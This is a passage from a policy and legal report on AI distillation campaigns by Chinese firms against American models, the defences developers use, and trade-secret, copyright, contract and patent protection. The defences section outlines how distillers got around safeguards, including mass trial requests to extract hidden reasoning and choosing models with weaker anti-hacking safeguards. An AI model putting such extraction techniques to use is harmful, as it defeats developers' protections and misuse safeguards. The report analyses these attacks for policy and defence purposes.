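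The ministry's September reply relied more on the second argument. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports a further complaint that American developers abuse their market power by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements.

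The charge of double standards has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot releases that model's weights for free, so nobody needed a false identity to use it. The ministry's replies don't address the fake accounts.

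### How much did it help?

The three agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI development rather than a supplement. Most of the published evidence is about the number of queries, not how much distillation contributed to the capability of the companies' models.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even divided among three companies, the exchanges would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. At the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, those would contain 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset.

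Sokhansanj, whose commentary the Institute for Law & AI published in July, draws the opposite lesson from the same count. DeepSeek made far fewer queries than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful, so distillation may not contribute much. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July weaken this argument for its newer models, but not for R1, which came out 18 months earlier. However, Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

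An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build its training systems, which is closer to using the model for engineering work than to copying it. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and Anthropic can say only that Moonshot kept at least some of the results.

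The agencies' lists of models leave the matter unresolved. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, and several of the listed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't available during the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot even includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

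The most serious individual charge is that Moonshot covertly distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports that a senior White House official made the accusation, and the agencies repeated it in September. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5 came out. That left little time for distillation, though MiniMax's overnight switch suggests that a company already set up to distill could use even a few weeks. Anthropic's September report, however, describes Moonshot's relayed requests as going overwhelmingly to Claude's Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's.

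Controlled experiments are better evidence, and DeepSeek published a good one alongside R1, using its own model as the teacher. It trained the same open 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. After large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, the model solved 47% of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. After training on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, it solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. So distillation can greatly improve a model that is well behind its teacher, and it doesn't need 16 million exchanges to do so. According to CNAS, Epoch AI's more limited measurements of public distilled models also showed meaningful gains on particular tests. Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figure in its report.

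None of these experiments measures how much distillation adds to a model that is already close to the frontier. Measuring that would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing American and Chinese models over time doesn't answer the question either. According to SCSP, the American lead on Epoch AI's index of overall capability fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The lead was therefore smallest before any of the specific dates the agencies give for companies other than DeepSeek. It grew while several of the alleged campaigns were running, although it might have grown faster without them. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't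 establish causation.

Copying may also produce uneven results. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This could be because K3 was trained on the outputs of a model with strong safeguards against hacking, or because its developer prioritized other abilities.

CNAS argues that the effort is itself evidence that distillation helps, since it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for competent companies to go to such trouble for nothing. This is reasonable, but fake accounts are cheap compared with a frontier training run, so even a modest benefit would justify them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports doubts about whether a teacher's outputs always improve a student and whether they help with reinforcement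 learning. The use of Claude as a judge makes the doubt about reinforcement learning less persuasive.

Distillation probably gave the accused companies real gains in the skills they targeted and saved them time and money. The public evidence does not show that it is central to their work.

### Defences, and who pays for them

Developers can try to deny distillers access, detect those who get it, or make the model's answers less useful for training. Each of these measures also affects honest customers.

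Anthropic blocks access from China and can require customers to prove their identity when an account looks suspicious. Impostors most often used its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened the checks there, and genuine students and founders now have to prove more about themselves. Identity checks work less well against resellers who use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and they do nothing to stop a company like SenseTime that buys transcripts from someone else.

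A single request for careful data analysis is innocent, so detection depends on patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on that request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other signs include accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), but a legitimate business that runs AI agents overnight would show both. Even at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign averaged only about 860 for each of its 3,500 accounts, which a programmer with a busy coding agent could plausibly reach.

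This is why Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time. Even so, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

A developer also can't look for patterns in traffic it never sees. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud send their requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Breaking that promise would make distillers easier to catch, but it would harm every customer who had relied on it. CNAS thinks developers have every incentive to stop the campaigns, since helping a competitor costs more than the fees bring in. That is probably right, but the fees don't seem trivial, given the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from rule-breaking customers.

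Most American developers now hide their models' full reasoning or provide only a summary. A summary is less useful for training another model, but it also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer. Distillers can sometimes still extract the full reasoning. In one experiment, a distiller sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract it. The vast majority failed, but the distiller then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found another way around the protection. Anthropic has responded by preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which probably also inconveniences some developers who have legitimate reasons to do so.

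The most aggressive approach is to spoil the answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced a method called antidistillation sampling in 2025. Normally a model picks its next token *y* according to its own probabilities, *p(y)*. With antidistillation sampling it picks in proportion to

p(y) · exp(λ · Δ(y))

where Δ(*y*) is an estimate of how much a student's error would rise if it trained on that token. The developer doesn't know who the student will be, so it makes the estimate with a small stand-in model. If λ is zero, the answers are normal. A larger λ does more damage to the student, but also pushes the teacher towards words it would not otherwise have chosen, so paying customers get worse answers. In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered text did worse than students trained on ordinary text from a teacher of similar accuracy. A later method retrains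 only the teacher's final layer to have a similar effect. The original tests used small models, and they can't establish how well the idea would work against a company that filters its data and checks the results.

The American agencies recommend a simpler approach, in which developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning or varying its style, or switch them to a weaker model. Developers are advised not to tell these users about the switch, because a distiller who notices will open another account. But an honest customer wrongly suspected would unknowingly get a worse model than they paid for, and so would have no reason to appeal. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures, so distillers may be more likely than honest customers to notice them.

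The clearest success against copying came from safeguards built to prevent misuse. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because these safeguards had degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Whether it is illegal

Distillers usually break the terms of service of the model they copy. But breach of contract is a fairly weak basis for suing a foreign company that signed up under false names, so American lawyers have looked for a stronger one.

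One possible claim is misappropriation of a trade secret, which is roughly valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can get them, but *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* suggests that a claim might still succeed. Compulife had a database of life insurance rates, from which the public could get individual quotes online. The defendants were accused of using automated queries to collect quotes on a huge scale. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit let the claim go ahead, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. The reasoning is that the database as a whole can be secret even if each quote is public, so someone who takes enough quotes may have taken the secret.

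A frontier developer could argue that an answer from its model is like a quote from Compulife's database, but Sokhansanj doubts the analogy. Compulife's defendants were reassembling a stored collection of information, and the case also involved the copying of software code. A distiller collects new text and ends up with different weights. Sokhansanj thought the position would change if distillers could obtain full, non-public chains of reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so, extracting reasoning it had tried to hide. If Anthropic can prove this in court, the claim looks considerably stronger than it did in July, at least for the hidden reasoning, though it would still be novel.

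Sokhansanj prefers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate it. But someone who returns under a false identity after the developer has cut them off may be bypassing an actual barrier. Because this theory would penalize the deception rather than the training, it wouldn't threaten anyone who distils openly or give developers ownership of everything their models write.

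He thinks such ownership threatens competition, since frontier developers themselves learned from published research, free software and other people's writing. Writers and publishers who have accused AI companies of training on their work without permission may have little sympathy for the companies' indignation at being copied.

### The American government's response

In a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He set out plans to help companies defend themselves and to hold the perpetrators accountable. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)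 reports that he also said the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. This is a more modest assessment than the security agencies gave in September.

The memorandum is a statement of policy. The administration followed it in July with a threat of sanctions from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In their September warning, the agencies listed what developers should look for and urged them to share what they found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun in the spring to exchange information about attacks, though competition law limits how much they can share.

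Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none. The bill would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at about $35 million through 2031.

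One sanction under consideration is the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic caught the company distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list may make it harder for a company to buy chips, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening an account under a false name.

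The bill had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A narrower proposal from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The committee's unanimous vote suggests that H.R. 8283 could survive the change of majority, but supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

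## Trade secrets, copyright and contracts

American developers can already use trade-secret law, copyright and contracts against people who take their work. Unlike patents, these protect information without requiring its owner to publish it. How much they help depends on how the information got out and who has it now.

### What counts as a trade secret

A company that sues over a stolen secret in the United States usually relies on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or a similar state law. It must first show that it had a trade secret. The information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and the company must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

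The company then has to show that the defendant misappropriated the secret. Acquiring it through improper means such as theft, bribery or hacking counts as misappropriation. Disclosing or using it also counts if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a thief or from someone who had a duty to keep it confidential.

Weights, training recipes, source code and even records of failed experiments can qualify as trade secrets. The owner doesn't register anything, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, but these need not be good enough to stop an intelligence service. Confidentiality agreements and access controls, which belong to RAND's lower levels of security, provide much of the evidence a company will need in court to show that its measures were reasonable.

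Anyone who independently discovers a trade secret owes the first inventor nothing and may publish it, which ends the secret for everyone. The DTSA also allows reverse engineering, or studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Independent discovery is a serious risk in AI because the leading laboratories work on similar problems with similar tools. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, a reasoning model whose methods OpenAI had kept secret.

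The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has nearly the same definition and allows the same two routes. It leaves criminal punishment to the member states, whereas stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the US. The Directive also gives broader protection to journalists and to people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing. It lets an owner act against goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. It is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as "goods".

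Chinese trade secret law differs most from American law in who has to prove what. If the owner shows that the accused had access to the secret and is using substantially the same information, the accused has to prove that it did nothing wrong. Courts can also award up to five times the loss for malicious and serious theft. On paper, this is more generous to owners than American law. But an owner in China has much less power to demand a rival's internal documents, so even evidence of access and similarity may be hard to get.

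### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied text and diagrams from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this got past Google's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the government's count, he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages by the spring of 2023.

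The secrets in the case described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. None of them was a set of model weights, but they could have saved a competitor years of work on the machines that train models.

Meanwhile, in 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of its documents, which mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was at work. After he gave a public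 talk to investors in late 2023, Google found out and cut off his access.

Lawyers for the former Google worker argued that the documents failed every part of the definition of a trade secret. They said Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents. They compared the documents to single pieces of a puzzle, worthless without the rest, on which Google had spent billions. They also said Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents, because it applied confidentiality labels haphazardly, even to a cartoon. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

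The argument about access was a good one, because a secret that 160,000 people can read is not very closely guarded. But on January 29, 2026, after only three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, because prosecutors' best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came from after the thefts they had charged. Those thefts ended in April 2023, and Ding applied for a state-sponsored "talent plan" that autumn. Even that evidence, Chhabria wrote, merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of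 economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria left the theft convictions in place.

Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison (Soha, *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*). Ding's lawyers wanted three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. They also pointed to Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding had never built a product with the documents (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought this too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

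Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

Ding left a trail of uploads. The secrets in xAI's case supposedly left in a job interview, which is much harder to reconstruct.

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching engineers to obtain trade secrets about the chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

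The second version focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on the later stages of Grok 4's training. xAI alleged that OpenAI invited Li to give a presentation about a past project, and that Li revealed training recipes and the results of comparing them. Li denies wrongdoing in a separate suit that xAI brought against him, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

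Lin dismissed the case permanently on June 15 in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Her main reason was that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew or should have known he was doing so. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and she did not want every such question to create a risk of liability.

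xAI's best detail was that the first slide carried the words "confidential material". Lin answered that Li might have used the slides only as notes, so the interviewers might never have seen the label. If they did see it, they might have thought it referred to Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep his job application quiet. And confidential information is not always a trade secret. A company facing innocent explanations like these has to allege facts that tend to rule them out.

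Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. She reasoned that OpenAI had at most received the secrets passively, and that a company acquires a secret under the DTSA only by doing something to get it. Other judges don't have to follow her, but if they do, a company can listen to whatever candidates volunteer and will be liable only if it knowingly uses the information or passes it on. Use is hard to prove from outside the company, and Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the thorniest questions the court never reached.

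Lin ruled that xAI had not alleged enough to go on to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. She did not decide whether Li had revealed anything. She also refused xAI's request for six months to look for evidence in its suit against Li, because a company is supposed to investigate before it sues. This seems fair to defendants, but it leaves the victim of a real theft in a difficult position, since the rival holds most of the evidence of what it knew. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees.

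### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in the same court on July 10, less than a month later. The case is about consumer devices rather than AI models, but the law is the same. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Apple's complaint reads as though its lawyers consulted Lin's order while drafting it.

Apple alleges that OpenAI took its secrets. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had moved to OpenAI, allegedly kept his Apple laptop and used a software bug to get into Apple's network and download dozens of files. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he allegedly wrote to a colleague who was still at Apple. Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, allegedly asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". Apple also says OpenAI misled an Apple supplier into performing a secret metal-finishing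 technique by pretending to have Apple's permission.

To prove knowledge, Apple can point to a document, whereas xAI had only inferences. Apple alleges that Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple paper, marked "Need to Know", about the security checks on departing staff. If this is true, OpenAI can hardly claim it did not know that Apple's information was confidential.

OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. It can also cite a case Apple won in 2020 against a start-up that complained Apple had hired its engineers and benefited from what they knew. The court held that employees may use their own knowledge for a new employer, because otherwise a trade-secret claim would effectively ban them from changing jobs.

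In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple records of its interviews with former Apple staff, but refused Apple's early requests for OpenAI's hardware research. The two sides' forensic experts disagree about whether Liu used one of Apple's files, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). At a hearing on October 14, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to preserve copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

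On November 27 OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets and of using unfair employment agreements to stop people from leaving. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that three days later Apple claimed to have identified at least 481 stolen secrets. Apple now says Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer and hid the confidentiality markings on some documents. These claims have not yet gone to trial.

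### Who pays, and when

American courts have so far been more willing to punish employees who take files than the companies that might benefit. Ding faces prison over documents that never became a product. xAI's suit against OpenAI ended before OpenAI had to hand over any documents, while Li must still defend the suit against him. Employees have usually signed a confidentiality agreement and left traces on their former employer's computers, so that employer can often build a case against them from its own records. To win against the new employer, it must show what people there knew, wanted and did.

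A company can still pay heavy damages when its products contain stolen material. Engineers who left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, took source code and thousands of documents with them. In 2020 an American jury ordered Hytera to pay $765 million, which the courts later reduced. Hytera's radios contained Motorola's own code, however, and a stolen training technique leaves nothing so recognisable in a model.

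The remedies also come late. Ding copied files for about a year before Google noticed, and Chhabria sentenced him more than four years after the first upload. By then the documents described hardware that was at least three years old. Apple got an enforceable promise much sooner, about three months after it sued, but hundreds of its employees had already moved to OpenAI.

Secrecy makes a lawsuit harder to bring, because a developer has to describe what it lost in enough detail for a judge to recognise it as a secret. Courts can seal documents, but the rival's lawyers will normally still see them. xAI did not file a copy of Li's slides, so Judge Lin couldn't tell how detailed they were, and she counted this against xAI.

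### Copyright in code and weights

Copyright covers computer code as written. It arises automatically, though an American owner has to register the work before suing. A rival who copies a developer's training software line by line infringes the copyright, even if the software was never secret.

Copyright doesn't cover ideas or methods. American law excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", so a rival who reads the software, understands the training trick and writes new code for it is probably free to do so under copyright law (though perhaps not under trade-secret law). Courts also refuse protection when there are only a few sensible ways to express an idea, because owning the words would then mean owning the idea. Shorter code is therefore less likely to be protected, which is bad for the secrets that Amodei described as worth $100 million and a few lines long.

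It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A developer can argue that the weights result from its staff's creative choices of data, design and training procedure. The case against copyright seems stronger, because no person chose the numbers. The EU has a separate right for databases that took a large investment, but its highest court held in 2004 that this right protects investment in gathering existing data, not in creating new data, so it probably doesn't cover weights either. If weights have no copyright, the licences that come with open-weight models may bind only people who agreed to them. Until closed weights become public, their owners can rely on trade-secret law, under which it doesn't matter how the numbers were produced.

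The same doubt now extends to code. In the United States, a work needs a human author to have copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture an AI system made, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office has said that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result, but people can own what they add, change or creatively arrange.

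A company like Anthropic, whose own models make most of the contributions to its codebase, could hold copyright in only parts of its code. An engineer who designs a program and reworks Claude's drafts probably has a good claim to the parts that show that work, but an engineer who approves the drafts unchanged may have none. In an infringement lawsuit, the defendant would presumably request the records of who wrote what and use the company's public claims about automation as evidence against it.

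In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging mistake. The files did not include Claude's weights. Programmers quickly copied the code to GitHub, a site for sharing software, and Anthropic sent takedown notices. These at first removed thousands of collections of code, some of them legitimate, and Anthropic withdrew most of the notices. Other programmers used AI to rewrite the tool in different programming languages and published the results.

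Trade-secret law offered little help, because much of the industry could read the code within a day. American law restricts people who know that a secret reached them by mistake, but not once the secret has become general knowledge. Copyright worked better against exact copies, because a takedown notice needs only a good-faith statement that the sender owns the work or acts for the owner. No judge had to decide how much of the code had a human author. Copyright is harder to use against the rewritten versions. A close translation can infringe, but a program that someone writes afresh from a description of what the original does generally doesn't. Writing such a program used to take a team of programmers months, and an AI model can now do much of the work.

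### Contracts

Contracts can cover what copyright leaves out, including ideas, but they bind only those who agree to them. For example, Apple's lawsuit accuses Liu and Tan of breaking their agreements with Apple, but Apple can't bring that claim against OpenAI, which never signed such an agreement.

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal or use the employer's secrets, even after leaving. Those secrets are hard to separate from the employee's general skill, which the employee may use in any job. A researcher who has spent two years finding out which training methods fail will avoid them in the next job almost without thinking. This involves no transfer of files, and the old employer might never find out.

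A non-compete agreement keeps a researcher out of rival companies for a time. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, and China allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, makes them void. Since 2024 the state has applied the ban even to agreements signed elsewhere, given employees a right to sue and required employers to tell staff that their non-competes are void. Employers can't get the same result under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which doesn't let a judge keep someone out of a job merely because of what that person knows.

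Lawyers widely assume that California's ban on non-compete agreements pushes companies there towards trade-secret suits, because they are one of the few ways left to restrain a departing engineer. Companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect, according to figures Mondaq cites.

Terms of service are contracts with customers, and they do little to deter someone who signs up under a false name, as the distillation campaigns have shown.

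None of these rights is much use against a foreign state. A state has signed no confidentiality agreement, and it usually can't be sued in American courts for spying. When the Democratic National Committee sued Russia for hacking its computers and stealing its files, including alleged trade secrets, a federal judge ruled in 2019 that Russia was immune. The US can charge individual spies, but it has to catch them to put them on trial. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. The rights may still help against a foreign company with offices, customers or money in the US.

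The US government has begun to use sanctions against companies out of its reach. It first imposed them under a 2022 law on intellectual-property theft in February 2026, as Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. On October 19 it sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised countermeasures, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan and says nobody contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The government can impose these sanctions without first proving its case to a jury. They may freeze a company's American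 assets and restrict its banking, which matters more to an international investor than to a start-up that, according to the judge, seemed unable to get off the ground.

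## Proving who had it first: patents and dated commitments

A patent, unlike trade-secret law, can stop a rival who makes the same discovery independently. Once it is granted, its owner can prevent anyone else from making, using or selling the invention until about 20 years after the application date. In return, the inventor has to publish a description that a skilled engineer could follow. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, which may be before they decide whether to grant the patent, so an inventor can lose the secret without getting a patent.

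A patent is often a poor way to protect a training method. It is useful only if its owner can detect infringement, and a rival's training runs take place out of sight. Patenting also requires publishing the method, which gives it to developers all over the world, while the patent applies only in the country that granted it. Most insights will be obsolete long before the patent's twenty-year term ends.

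### First to file

Nearly every country gives the patent to the first inventor to file for it. The US used to give it to the first to invent, but a 2011 reform changed this to the first to file, as Biagioli (2012) notes in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, a history of how scientists and inventors have claimed priority.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method in January and keeps it secret. In June a rival discovers the same method and files for a patent. The rival can get the patent, because a secret invention generally doesn't count against the novelty of a later one. The laboratory's notes dated January make no difference, and the laboratory may have to stop using its own method.

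The prior-user defence is meant to prevent this, but it is narrow in the US. The laboratory must have used the method commercially in the country at least a year before the rival filed, so five months is not enough. Internal use counts, and that probably includes training a model that the laboratory sells. The laboratory needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If it succeeds, it can keep using the method but can't license it to others. Britain and China have similar defences that don't require a full year of use.

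A developer also can't use a method secretly for years and then patent it when a rival gets close. In 2024 a US appeals court confirmed that an inventor who sells products made by a secret process loses the right to patent that process after a year. The case was about an artificial sweetener, but its reasoning might well apply to selling answers from a model trained by a secret method.

If a rival patents an idea it stole from a laboratory, the laboratory can challenge the patent, but it has to show that the rival got the idea from it. The laboratory can also publish the method first to prevent anyone from patenting it, but the method is then no longer secret. American law requires a human inventor, so a developer whose models do much of its research may be unable to patent methods that the models devised by themselves.

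### Which AI methods the US will patent

American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014) the Supreme Court applied this rule to software. Courts first ask whether a patent is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they ask whether the patent adds an "inventive concept", which has to be more than an instruction to carry out the idea on a computer. AI patents are vulnerable under this rule because much of AI is mathematics.

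An early comparison probably exaggerated the risk that an AI patent application would be rejected. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, reported that examiners had initially rejected over 90% of recent AI-related applications, compared with an overall rejection rate of 48%. But examiners initially reject most applications of every kind, and grant many of them after changes.

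The Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals, has since ruled in several AI patent cases, including three covered in Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026). In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), it rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule events and plan television coverage, because they only applied established methods to a new kind of data. In July 2026 it rejected patents on analysing dental images. Some of these required training on more than 1,000 images, but the court thought that training on a particular kind of data was part of how machine learning works. In a case about detecting malicious software, it held that an inventor can't rely on an improvement that appears in the patent's description but not in its claims, the sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing.

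The US patent office has become more open to patents on AI. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied for a patent on a way of training models to learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI Related Inventions*. The office's appeal board rejected the application as an abstract idea, but in September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director reversed that decision. USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) made the reversal a precedent for later cases at the office. The claims still stood rejected as obvious, so DeepMind had not won its patent.

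The office's view doesn't bind the courts, which can cancel patents it grants. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). Lawyers think the prospects for AI patents have improved but that the office can still be hard to persuade (Davis, 2026, *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*). A better way to train models now has a reasonable chance of being patented, while a new use for an existing model has much less. But infringement is hardest to detect for training methods.

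### Secrecy orders

An inventor who applies for a US patent shows the invention to the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Disclosing the invention while the order is in force is a crime. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The inventor can ask for compensation.

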